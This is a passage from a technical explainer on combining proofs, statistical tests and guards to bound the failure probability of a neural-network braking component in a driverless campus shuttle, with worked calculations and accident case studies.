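Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They could certify a correct answer for 49% of the photographs against changes of size up to 0.5, for 37% up to 1, and for 19% up to 2. Each certificate took 110 seconds. An ordinary decision from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the vote was inconclusive for 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1%.

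These radii are small compared with noise that affects the whole image. If each of a photograph's 150,528 numbers changes by one brightness step out of 255, the total change has size 1.5, which is three times the radius certified for 49% of the photographs. A certificate for the shuttle would therefore be relevant to M3 only if the camera's noise fits within the certified radius.

### Adding up cells

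To get from stable decisions to correct ones, Dong and colleagues assume that images with different correct labels are at least a certain distance apart. All images in a small enough region then have the same correct label.

They divide the input space into cells of that size and calculate the probability of a misclassification as

λ = Σ wᵢλᵢ,

where wᵢ is the share of real use that falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell.

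To estimate wᵢ, they replace each recorded input with a small probability distribution centred on it and add up the distributions. To estimate λᵢ, they run the network on random inputs from the cell. They take the correct label from the recorded data and count a cell with conflicting labels as failing every time. If a cell contains no recorded data, they use the label the network gives most often there.

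They first applied the model to points in a square, each in one of two classes. In the main example, the closest points from different classes were about 0.004 apart, so they divided the square into 62,500 cells.

| Data | Error rate on test data | Estimate from the cells | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

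If the test data follow the operating distribution, the error rate on them directly estimates the same probability. Yet that rate is between 1.5 and almost 10 times the model's upper bound. Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the networks' robustness, but the empty cells could also explain them, which would be less reassuring. The network's own majority vote sets the label in an empty cell, so if the network is wrong throughout the cell, the wrong label counts as correct and the cell appears to have no errors. The gap is smallest for the dense data, which fits this explanation. The upper bound allows for chance variation in the estimates but not for a wrong assumption about labels.

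With images, there are too many cells to examine them all. For colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, the study uses a second network to compress each image from 196,608 numbers to eight, and estimates the operating distribution from the compressed images. It then examines cells around a random sample of the recorded images. The resulting bound accounts for the uncertainty from sampling the cells, but not for errors in wᵢ and λᵢ, which the study treats as negligible.

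Two of the case studies used the YOLOv3 network. In one, a simulated underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and a docking cage. In the other, a real ground robot had to recognise five traffic signs. Both sets of estimates stabilised as more cells were sampled. Training on deliberately disturbed images lowered the estimated failure probability for the underwater vehicle. For the ground robot, the same kind of training cut average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the study warns that such training can make a network less reliable overall.

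Dong and colleagues list unsolved problems: learning the operating distribution from sparse data, finding the correct label for unrecorded images, knowing how inputs are spread within a cell, finding rare errors within it, and choosing a fair sample from the many cells. They doubt that any other method achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions.

They also suggest using proofs inside the cells. If a verifier can prove the network right in only part of a cell, the engineers can count the rest as failing. When the network has many inputs, this is useful only if the proved region spans almost the full width of the cell. A region half as wide as its cell in each dimension covers a quarter of it when there are two inputs, 0.4% when there are eight, and practically none of it when there are thousands.

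Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, use a simpler formula for driverless vehicles. After tᵢ successful tests in cell i and no failures, they estimate the failure probability as

Σ wᵢ / (2 + tᵢ).

Suppose the shuttle has passed 2,700 tests with pedestrians and 300 with cyclists, but nobody has tested it with fallen branches. With the usual mix of obstacles, its estimated probability of failure per encounter is 0.0009. In the week after the storm, when branches make up 5% of encounters, the estimate rises to 0.026. It would take 134 successful tests with branches to bring the estimate back below 10⁻³. The shuttle's component never brakes for a branch, so the first of those tests would expose the fault.

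The formula gives a best estimate, not an upper limit. This estimate becomes very pessimistic with many cells because an untested cell counts as failing half the time.

### Calculating the probability of a violation

If engineers have a formula for the input distribution, a verifier can put guaranteed limits on the failure probability without testing. It divides the input space into boxes and tries to prove that the network is always right or always wrong in each one. The total probability of the boxes where the network is always wrong is the lower limit. Adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives the upper limit.

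Suppose the small network's two inputs are each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and an output above 0.5 counts as a violation. If the input space is divided into 16 equal boxes, interval arithmetic proves that eight are safe and two always violate the limit, leaving six undecided. The probability of a violation is therefore between 12.5% and 50%. With 64 boxes, the range narrows to between 22% and 41%. The true value is 31.25%.

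*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) speeds this up by splitting the most probable undecided boxes first. On a set of problems about the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, its verifier averaged 21 seconds, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier one. The bounds it computes are certain to hold if the distribution is right and rounding errors do no harm, which the method does not yet check.

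The verifier must be able to calculate the probability of any box of inputs from a formula for their distribution. Nobody has such a formula for the images a shuttle will see on a campus. The method is better suited to networks with a few physical inputs, such as a controller that receives distance and speed.

Even with few inputs, the undecided boxes can leave a wide range between the proven limits. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use random samples to find the border between safe and unsafe inputs, then place the boxes along it. The samples only guide the splitting, so the limits are still proven.

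| Networks tested | Inputs | Probability left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Nine aircraft networks | 5 | 1.5% to 7.6% |
| Rocket-landing controllers, four problems | 9 | 7.9% to 65% |

Even the smallest of these gaps is 15 times M3's target of 0.1%. Li and colleagues stopped splitting a box once its probability fell below a chosen threshold, so longer runs would narrow the gaps. They acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow out of control as inputs are added.

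For M3, engineers need only a formula for the sensor noise around one recorded image at a time, not a description of every possible image. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) checks whether a network keeps its decision with at least 95% probability under such noise. It splits the problem into cases by whether the network's ReLUs are active, instead of dividing the range of each pixel.

With two minutes per problem, this verifier settled every case for some small image networks, but only a third of cases for the hardest of the networks trained on small colour photographs. On benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition, the better of its two versions settled 57% of problems for networks that sort photographs into 100 classes, while the verifier from Boetius and colleagues settled 7%. On the aircraft networks, which have only five inputs, the first verifier settled 48% and the one from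 Boetius and colleagues settled 92%.

The guarantee in Wang and Tsiotras is partly statistical. Proofs give linear bounds on the network's output, but the verifier uses random samples to estimate the probability of staying within those bounds. The statistical confidence in the final answer was above 99.99% in nearly all cases. However, a decision that holds under 95% of the noise can still change one time in 20. If every image only just met that standard, M3's probability would be 5%, fifty times the target.

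### A proposal for statistical guarantees

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that engineers should aim for a provable statistical guarantee, because the environment is too uncertain for absolute proof to be feasible. This guarantee has the same form as a rareness claim.

They propose that engineers first analyse and test the whole system, including how its parts interact, and then examine the learned component in detail. The whole system determines what kind of claim engineers need about the component. An average failure probability is enough if the component's failures are unrelated to those of other parts; otherwise, they need a claim about each individual input. For the shuttle, they need a claim about each input if the attendant tends to overlook the same people in dark clothes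 as the camera does.

Bensalem and colleagues think a learned component is unlikely to achieve such a guarantee alone, so they add a guard, a separate mechanism that checks or overrides the component. The guard records the numbers the network computes internally for known examples, groups similar ones, and draws a box around each group. It accepts a decision if the network's numbers fall in a box of correct examples and rejects it if they fall in a box of errors.

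The engineers would then estimate how often the guard is wrong within each box and how often a new input falls in any box. Bensalem and colleagues leave the formula for combining these estimates to future work.

A simple combination is possible but needs many examples. Suppose the guard has 100 boxes of correct examples, and the engineers want 95% confidence that the error probability is below 10⁻³ in every box. Each box then needs 99.95% confidence, which takes about 7,600 new examples without an error, or 760,000 in total. Pooling all the accepted decisions would reduce the total to 2,995, but would limit only the average error probability.

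The larger test would make the claim less dependent on the operating distribution. If a new route brings more cyclists and fewer pedestrians, the limit still holds as long as the situations within each box stay the same. Inputs with fallen branches would be safe only if the guard rejected them, and it might not, because a network that does not respond to branches may compute nearly the same numbers for a blocked path as for a clear one.

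## How are proved and tested failure modes combined in one claim?

The shuttle's operator wants to know how likely the braking component is to fail in any way during an encounter. The engineers have a proof about M1 (commands outside the permitted range), tests for M2 (missed obstacles) and a mixture of both for M3 (decisions changed by noise). A simple rule joins them:

P(M1 or M2 or M3) ≤ P(M1) + P(M2) + P(M3).

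This sum rule holds whether or not the failure modes are independent. The sum is exact if two modes never occur together. Otherwise it counts the encounters where both occur twice, and so overestimates the chance of failure. The overestimate is limited because the chance of any failure is at least that of the most probable mode. With three modes, the sum is at most three times the true value.

The targets of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³ and 10⁻³ add up to 2.01 × 10⁻³. Showing that the three modes are independent would lower this limit only to 2.009 × 10⁻³, so it isn't worth doing here.

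A combined limit doesn't replace the separate targets. A component that sends a forbidden command on 5 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, and has a probability of 7 × 10⁻⁴ for each of the other modes, would stay within the combined limit of 2.01 × 10⁻³. But it would brake too hard for standing passengers 50 times as often as M1's target allows. The sum also covers only the failure modes on the engineers' list.

### Why a bound and a doubt do not add

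The sum rule applies to failure probabilities, which the engineers don't know. For M2, they have a 95% confidence upper bound of 10⁻³, based on 2,995 demands without a miss. For M1, they have a 1% doubt about the proof. Adding 0.001 and 0.01 gives a meaningless number, because the first is a bound on how often a failure happens and the second is the chance that an argument is wrong.

Holding both to a standard of "95% confidence" hides the difference. The assessor is 99% sure that M1 never occurs, so M1 meets the standard before anyone runs a test. Yet without tests, the remaining 1% doubt can contribute up to 10⁻² to the expected failure probability. At 100 obstacles a day, that limit is an average of one forbidden command a day, from a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 100.

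Turning M2's bound into an expected probability doesn't work well either. Bishop and colleagues show that if an assessor says only that a failure probability is at most y, with doubt x, the expected failure probability could be as high as

x + y − xy.

For M2 this is 0.05 + 0.001 − 0.00005, or about 0.051, because the assessor hasn't ruled out that the component misses every obstacle. The tests contradict that possibility, since the component handled 2,995 obstacles in a row. The bound leaves out most of what the tests showed, so the assessor has to use the test results directly.

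Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) make a similar distinction in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. A probability can be part of a claim, as in "the component misses at most one obstacle in a thousand", or measure someone's confidence in a claim that contains no probability, as in "the component never exceeds the permitted maximum". An argument may need both kinds, but it has to express every failure mode in the same form before adding the probabilities.

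### Adding expected probabilities

One way is to calculate an expected failure probability for each mode and add them up. This works even if the assessor's doubts about the modes are related, because an expected probability is an average, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

For M1, a proof with 1% doubt, combined with 2,995 successful tests, gives a worst case of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, provided the tests could have revealed a forbidden command.

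Nobody can claim that M2 never occurs, so the assessor has to start from some other belief. Suppose the development records make the assessor 90% confident, before the tests, that M2's probability is at most y = 5 × 10⁻⁴. In the worst case, the 90% sits exactly at y and the other 10% sits at whichever higher value z does the most harm. After n successes, the expected failure probability is then

[0.9y(1 − y)ⁿ + 0.1z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [0.9(1 − y)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − z)ⁿ].

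Bishop and colleagues calculated this to be about 0.1 before any tests, 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ after 100 successes, 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ after 1,000 and 5.13 × 10⁻⁴ after 2,995.

The assessor's initial confidence matters little. After 2,995 successes, starting at 50% instead of 90% gives 5.9 × 10⁻⁴, and starting at 10% gives 8.7 × 10⁻⁴, which still meets the target.

For M3, the engineers can add noise to one image from each of the same 2,995 encounters. If no decision changes and the assessor starts with the same belief as for M2, the result is again 5.13 × 10⁻⁴.

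The engineers should run these noise tests even on the images that the verifier has certified, because the verifier may be wrong. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that its certificates are worthless, and it has certified 96% of the images. If nobody tests those images, this possibility could add 0.001 × 0.96, or 9.6 × 10⁻⁴, to M3's expected probability. That is nearly the whole target, and a few minutes of computer testing could remove almost all of it.

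The three expected probabilities add up to 1.03 × 10⁻³, about half of the combined target. Over a year of 36,500 encounters, the operator should expect at most about 38 failures on average. Nearly all would be missed obstacles or decisions changed by noise, which the attendant would have to catch.

### Sharing out the permitted error

The other way is to make a true-or-false claim about each mode, such as "M2's probability is at most 10⁻³", and add up the chances that the claims are wrong. This applies the sum rule to doubts instead of failures. To be 95% confident that all three claims are true, the engineers can allow a total doubt of 5%.

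M1 uses up 1%. If M2 and M3 get 2% each, both need a bound with 98% confidence, which takes

ln 0.02 / ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,911 demands

without a failure. The original 2,995 demands would not be enough. They support 95% confidence in M2 and 95% in M3, and with M1's 1% the doubts add up to 11%. Three claims that each seem to meet a 95% standard guarantee only 89% confidence in all of them together.

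| | M1 | M2 | M3 | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 2.01 × 10⁻³ |
| Expected probability after 2,995 demands | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.13 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.13 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.03 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper limit after 3,911 demands | 0 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Doubt about that limit | 1% | 2% | 2% | 5% |

M1's 1% is an assessor's degree of belief, while M2's 2% is the error rate of a statistical method, so strictly they can't be added either. But Littlewood and Wright showed that an assessor who considers every failure probability equally plausible before the test reaches the same bound with one fewer demand. The assessor can therefore read the 2% as a degree of belief too.

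This method requires no tests for M1, because it accounts only for whether a claim might be wrong and not for how much harm would follow. Also, if the proof doubt for M1 were 5%, no allowance for doubt would be left for M2 and M3. Even 2,995 successful tests would reduce that doubt only to about 4.9%, because a component with a failure rate slightly above 10⁻⁵ would almost certainly pass them. Engineers who rely on a proof should therefore calculate the expected probability as well.

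Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend adding up doubts throughout an assurance case but no longer do so in general, because confidence dwindles between the evidence and the top claim. One of their examples, from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and Krook, 2025), is the claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI system offline within a week. The developer would have to detect a new kind of cyberattack, update the safety case and then remove the system, and confidence in these steps was 48%, 81% and 56%. The doubts add up to 115%, which leaves no confidence in the claim. Multiplying the three numbers gives 21.8%, which is correct here because each number is the confidence in a step given that the earlier steps succeeded. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but trying improved the argument.

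For separate hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a weighted average. If 60% of the concern is about one hazard, 30% about another and 10% about the two together, and confidence in the corresponding parts of the argument is 90%, 95% and 80%, the average is 90.5%. For the shuttle's first 2,995 demands, an average with equal weights would be 96.3%. That is too high to be the probability that all three claims are true, which can't exceed 95%, the confidence in the weakest claim. An average makes sense when only one of several situations applies at a time, such as when the next encounter is by day, at dusk or at night. Adding the doubts is still the safe calculation for the claim that every failure mode meets its target.

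### What it costs to split a claim

Suppose the engineers want 95% confidence that M2 or M3 occurs on at most one demand in a thousand. If they check for both failures on every demand, 2,995 demands with neither are enough, because the zero-failure rule works for any event they define, including "M2 or M3". The same run also limits each mode to 10⁻³, because neither mode can be more probable than "M2 or M3", so the engineers don't have to divide the permitted error between the modes.

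If they instead limit each mode to 5 × 10⁻⁴ with 97.5% confidence and add the results, they need

ln 0.025 / ln(1 − 0.0005) ≈ 7,376 demands.

Halving the limit doubles the length of the test, and halving the permitted error adds another 23%. If M2 and M3 need different encounters, the total is 14,752 encounters. If ten modes are tested on the same encounters, each with a tenth of the limit and a tenth of the permitted error, the test takes nearly 53,000 encounters. The shuttle would need almost a year and a half to complete that test, compared with a month for the pooled test.

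Pooling M2 and M3 also improves the shuttle's confidence calculation. They can share an error of 4%, which reduces the number of demands needed from 3,911 to 3,218, and the limit on their total falls from 2 × 10⁻³ to 10⁻³.

Bounding failure modes separately weakens the combined claim more than testing them separately does. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (2026) gives the example of a system that works only if both of its parts work. One part has passed six tests and the other has passed eight. Bounding each part at 95% confidence and multiplying the results supports 90% confidence that the system works at least 41.7% of the time. Calculating one bound for the whole system from the same tests raises this to 68.1%.

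The joint calculation finds the pair of reliabilities that makes 14 successes most likely for a given overall system reliability R. In this worst case, the part with eight tests is perfect and all the unreliability is in the part with six. The chance of 14 successes is then R⁶, and setting this to 0.1 gives R = 0.681.

By the same reasoning, the shuttle's engineers could test M2 on 2,995 encounters and M3 on 2,995 different ones. If nothing failed, they could claim with 95% confidence that the two probabilities add up to at most 10⁻³. This would take 5,990 encounters instead of 14,752.

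A single failure weakens a pooled claim more than it weakens separate ones. If noise changes one decision during the run of 2,995 demands, the pooled bound rises to about 1.6 × 10⁻³. That is then the tightest bound the engineers can claim for M2, even though the component missed nothing. They can't switch to separate bounds after seeing the results, because that would make the stated confidence wrong.

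Separate claims are worth the extra work when the failure modes differ in a way that matters. M1 needs its own claim because its target is a hundred times stricter than M2's. A pooled limit of 10⁻³ would be too loose for M1, and a pooled limit of 10⁻⁵ would take 299,572 demands to test and require M2 to be a hundred times rarer than necessary. When a target is too strict to test, as M1's nearly is, engineers have to separate that mode from the others to prove it.

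Failure modes can also differ in how testers judge them. A computer can judge M1 and M3, but M2 depends on people's labels, and any misses that people overlook weaken the whole pooled claim.

Some modes depend more on the operating distribution than others. If the shuttle moves to a new route, M1's proof remains valid, but the engineers have to repeat their tests for M2. If a single claim pooled both modes, the whole claim would lapse after the move.

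### Proofs with measured assumptions

Proofs and tests can also support each other within a single claim. Huang, Meyer and Oriol (2026), in *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification*, turn failed proofs into test cases that help programmers find bugs, but this doesn't produce a failure probability. For a safety claim, it is more useful to prove that nothing can go wrong while certain assumptions hold, and then measure how often they fail. If the proof is right, then

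P(failure) ≤ P(assumption 1 fails) + P(assumption 2 fails) + …

In *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) describe such an argument for the guarantee that a self-driving car never hits a pedestrian. They use a simplified model to show what the proof would need to assume.

| Part of the model | Assumption |
|---|---|
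| Sensing | Within range, the car never places a pedestrian more than a fixed distance too far away, and never places one who is ahead of it behind it |
| Planning | The car requests its hardest braking as soon as the situation stops being safe |
| Acting | The real acceleration exceeds the requested one by no more than a fixed amount |
| Surroundings | Pedestrians move no faster than a fixed speed |

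The target comes from how many accidents people will accept. Suppose they accept one impact below 10 km/h in 100,000 hours of driving, and the car has to deal with a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours. Then at most one such encounter in 100 may end in an impact. Krook and colleagues divide this 0.01 among sensing, planning and acting, so that the probabilities of violating the three assumptions add up to at most 0.01.

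The proof covers every combination of errors within the assumed limits. Engineers therefore need to know only how often errors exceed the limits, not how the errors are distributed. They can check the sensing assumption on recorded data, without driving the whole car, and can reuse the recordings after changing the planning software. The tests also don't have to produce any collisions or near misses.

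No part of the 0.01 is allocated to the surroundings. Krook and colleagues assume a maximum pedestrian speed, which someone still has to validate. A cautious engineer would estimate how often people exceed it and add that estimate as a fourth term.

A version for the shuttle needs only school physics. Suppose the shuttle travels at 1.5 metres per second, and its brakes respond within half a second and then slow it by at least 1 metre per second every second. It stops within

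1.5 × 0.5 + 1.5² / (2 × 1) ≈ 1.9 metres.

So if the component commands this braking at least 2 metres before a stationary obstacle, the shuttle can't hit it. If the command is late or missing on at most 10⁻³ of demands, and the brakes fall short on at most 10⁻⁵, the probability of a collision is at most 1.01 × 10⁻³, even if the attendant does not intervene. M2's tests would have to count late braking as a miss. The permitted error would also have to cover both measured limits and any doubt about the proof, such as whether it accounts for the hill on campus.

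### Why a guard multiplies

Any one of a component's failure modes is enough to cause harm, so their probabilities add. With a guard, harm requires both the component and the guard to fail, so the calculation is different.

Their failure probabilities can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. Suppose the shuttle has two cameras with different networks, either of which can stop it. Dusk accounts for 1% of encounters. Each network misses 10% of obstacles at dusk and none at other times, so each misses 10⁻³ of obstacles overall. Multiplying the two overall rates gives 10⁻⁶. But even if the networks' misses at dusk are independent of each other, both miss the same obstacle there with probability 0.1 × 0.1. They therefore fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of all encounters, a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ obtained by multiplying the overall rates.

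In general, for two mechanisms A and B,

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θA, θB),

where θA and θB are the chances that A and B fail on a given kind of demand. Their covariance is positive when the same demands tend to be hard for both. In the dusk example it is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, almost the whole result. Littlewood and Rushby point out that experiments with separately written programs have found such dependence, and that engineers can't easily estimate the covariance for a particular system.

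They avoid the problem by making a different kind of claim about the guard. Let pA be the probability that the component fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the guard is imperfect. A perfect guard never fails, so

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB.

The inequality assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect guard fails every time the component does. The multiplication is valid because imperfection is a property of the guard as a whole and doesn't change from one encounter to the next. For given values of pA and pB, a difficult encounter at dusk makes the component more likely to fail but doesn't make the guard more likely to be imperfect.

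M1 is a good candidate for this argument. Suppose a few lines of ordinary code, rather than the network itself, clip the network's output. If the network issues a forbidden command on 10⁻³ of demands, and there is a 1% chance that the clipping code is imperfect, the probability that a forbidden command reaches the brakes is at most 10⁻⁵, which is M1's target.

### Faults that the component and guard share

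An assessor doesn't know pA and pB exactly, and doubts about them may be linked. If the network performs badly in tests, the assessor might suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, in which case the guard may be wrong too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such worries into one number, C, the assessor's probability of a fault common to both. They assume that a common fault makes both fail every time, so the expected failure probability is at most

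C + PA × PB,

where PA and PB are the assessor's averages for pA and pB. With C = 10⁻⁵, PA = 10⁻³ and PB = 10⁻², which they consider plausible for a well-designed system, the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵.

The result can't fall below C, however good the two parts are. If PA and PB were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby take this as a reason to be sceptical of claims of extremely high reliability, or as a sign that their simplification is too crude for such claims.

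The network and the clipping code use the same permitted maximum, so if the designers set it too high, both will allow dangerous braking. If an assessor gives this error a probability of 0.5%, C is 5 × 10⁻³, which is 500 times the product of the other two terms. If testers then check 2,995 demands and find that standing passengers stay on their feet in all of them, C falls to about 6 × 10⁻⁷ under the worst-case formula d/(e × n).

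In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved the fuel had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit was monitoring the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that unit's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. A mistaken rule about when a fuel computer counted as healthy therefore blocked the alarm.

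A guard against missed obstacles is harder to justify than one against forbidden commands. Engineers might prove that a sensor on the shuttle's bumper triggers the brakes whenever an echo returns from within 2 metres, but a person in a thick coat may return only a weak echo. Littlewood and Rushby treat the match between what a guard measures and what it should detect as a matter of reliability, not perfection, because it varies from one demand to the next. The proof therefore doesn't justify multiplying the probabilities.

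One form of multiplication is always valid:

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(sensor misses | camera misses).

To use it, the engineers have to test the sensor on obstacles that the camera has missed. To show with 95% confidence that the sensor misses at most one in 100 of these obstacles, they need 299 of them, and the sensor must detect every one. If the camera misses one obstacle in a thousand, collecting 299 misses takes about 299,000 encounters, unless the engineers recreate known misses on a test track. They have to test the attendant in the same way, since the shuttle's targets are based on the assumption that the attendant overlooks only one in 100 of the component's misses.

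### The guard's own failures

A guard can also cause harm by acting when it shouldn't. If the bumper sensor triggers hard braking for a drifting leaf, the passengers fall just as they would after a forbidden command. These false activations add to the risk, even if the guard prevents other harm.

Littlewood and Rushby weigh the two effects in a formula for systems in which a guard monitors a component that runs continuously:

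risk per hour ≤ c₁(S₁ + F × P₁) + c₂(S₂ + G × P₂).

The first half covers failures the guard doesn't catch. Each causes a loss of c₁, the component fails at rate F, and P₁ is the probability that the guard is capable of overlooking a failure. The second half covers false alarms. Each causes a loss of c₂, P₂ is the probability that the guard is capable of raising one, and G is how often it would do so. S₁ and S₂ are the rates of uncaught failures and false alarms caused by parts that the component and guard share.

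Even a P₁ of 10⁻³ cuts the first kind of risk, apart from S₁, by a factor of a thousand. F doesn't reduce the risk of false alarms, because a false alarm can occur without the component failing. If false alarms have serious consequences, P₂ may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. It can be higher, perhaps 10⁻³, if tests show that even a flawed guard would rarely raise a false alarm.

In 1997, the crew of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. A monitor was designed to treat data showing such a fast roll as a sign of a faulty data connection, which the system then reset. The monitor had followed its specification, so proving that its code met the specification would not have helped.

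### When the guard is only nearly perfect

Since successful tests can't rule out a very rare flaw, they may never raise an assessor's confidence that a guard is perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, therefore replace perfection with *quasi-perfection*, which means a failure probability below some ε so small that the guard will probably never fail in its working life.

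A nuclear protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years has a 99% chance of no failures if ε is 10⁻⁴. The shuttle meets 365,000 obstacles in ten years, so it would need an ε of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ for the same chance.

If pB is now the probability that the guard is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

P(both fail) ≤ ε(1 − pB) + pA × pB.

The first term allows for a quasi-perfect guard that occasionally fails, and setting ε to zero gives the original result. Successful tests can now raise confidence in the guard, but very many are needed. In one illustration with an ε of 10⁻⁶, the limit on pB falls from 10% to 2.5% after 100,000 successful tests, and to about one in a million after ten million tests.

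The assessor can also combine confidence bounds instead of averages. Littlewood and Rushby quote the rule for a possibly perfect guard as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that both fail on fewer than one demand in 100 million. The rule holds even if the assessor's doubts about pA and pB are related.

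Such a bound can look far more reassuring than it should. Zhao and colleagues imagine an assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that pB is below 10⁻², with an ε of 10⁻⁷. The assessor can then be 90% confident that the system's failure probability is below 2 × 10⁻⁷. But the expected failure probability could still be about 0.05, which is 250,000 times higher, because the assessor hasn't ruled out a 5% chance that the component always fails and the guard is useless.

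If the assessor can also be certain that pA is at most 10⁻³ and pB at most 0.1, the expected probability drops to 5.2 × 10⁻⁶. These two modest claims reduce it nearly ten thousandfold. Lowering the two original limits at the same 95% confidence would have left it at about 0.05.

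## What can invalidate the combined claim?

The shuttle's engineers can put an upper limit of roughly one or two in a thousand on the combined probability of M1 (commands outside the permitted range), M2 (missed obstacles) and M3 (decisions changed by noise). This limit means little if the list leaves out a way the shuttle could hurt people, if the proof and the tests share a mistake, or if someone starts choosing inputs that make the component fail. Some critics also reject putting numbers on confidence in an argument, and others doubt that anyone can assure the safety of a learned component at all.

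### Harms missing from the list

In 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them under the wheels of a self-driving taxi, which dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such an event.

The shuttle could do something similar without any of its three listed failures. Suppose it brakes correctly for a man who then falls, and pulls away once he is too low for the camera to see. The component detected him in time, kept its commands within the permitted range, and was not affected by noise. Other harms involve no collision, such as the dozens of incidents San Francisco has reported in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency crews.

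The best reply is to have the testers record anything that hurts or endangers someone. Then 2,995 encounters without such an event limit the total probability of harm per encounter to 10⁻³ with 95% confidence, whether or not anyone listed the cause. The testers have to keep watching until the person is clear of the shuttle, or they will count the dragging as a success. They also have to watch between encounters, or they will miss a blocked ambulance.

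This run covers unlisted failures only if their probability is above its bound. A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁴ has a 74% chance of not appearing in 2,995 encounters, yet it would occur about once every 100 days in operation. If it were as serious as M1, that would be ten times the acceptable rate.

An assessor with some confidence in the list can get a figure lower than the 95% bound by using the method for proof doubt. If the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the list omits something, 2,995 encounters without an unlisted harm reduce the expected probability of one to at most 9.3 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor puts that chance at 90%, the limit is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. An assessor who is certain that the list is incomplete gets no limit from this method and must use the 95% bound.

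Operators can also widen a system's use in steps, an approach that Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. Each period without failures helps to justify a longer one. An assessor who is 95% sure the shuttle's list is complete and has seen a month without an unlisted harm can be about 96% sure of ten more such months. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, but consider it ethical if the initial risk is already tolerable.

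During this time, the operator can watch for small violations that precede serious ones. If a car often comes within a metre of pedestrians, something is not working as intended, even if nobody has been hurt. Counting how often the shuttle moves off with someone within a metre might reveal the danger to a fallen person before anybody is hurt.

### One mistake behind the proof and the tests

The shuttle's braking proof assumes that the component commands braking at least 2 metres before a stationary obstacle. Suppose the camera's distance scale is wrong, so that an obstacle 1.7 metres away appears 2 metres away. If the component waits until the last permitted moment, the shuttle will reach the obstacle at about 0.6 metres per second.

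The proof is valid, but its assumption is false. Tests on recorded images won't reveal this if the testers use distances from the same camera to judge whether the command came in time. They could record 2,995 apparent successes even if the shuttle brakes too late every time.

Two lines of evidence can therefore be much weaker together than they look. If the proof and the tests each had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of both being wrong would be 0.25%. But if both rely on the same distance scale, and there is a 1% chance that the scale is bad, the chance of both being wrong is at least 1%. The common-cause term C limits what a guard can add in the same way.

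Engineers can check a suspected shared assumption with a method that doesn't depend on it, such as using a tape measure on a test track. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) also recommends checking in service for signs that the assumptions no longer hold. The system then needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state, since switching off the controller of a moving car is dangerous.

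Adding sensors may not help if their outputs all go through the same flawed step. The Uber test car that killed a woman walking a bicycle in Arizona in 2018 had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that radar classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before the impact. Lidar then classified her as "other", a vehicle, "other" again and a bicycle. The software that combined the sensor data kept switching between these classifications and never correctly predicted her path.

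The same weakness affects guards that check a car's planned movements against the output of the car's own perception system. If that system misses a pedestrian, the guard's check leaves the pedestrian out too. A guard with its own, simpler perception could treat everything in the road as an unidentified object and keep the car a safe distance from it. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this to improve safety, but they see no feasible way to confirm that two perception systems fail independently. Tests can support only modest confidence that they do.

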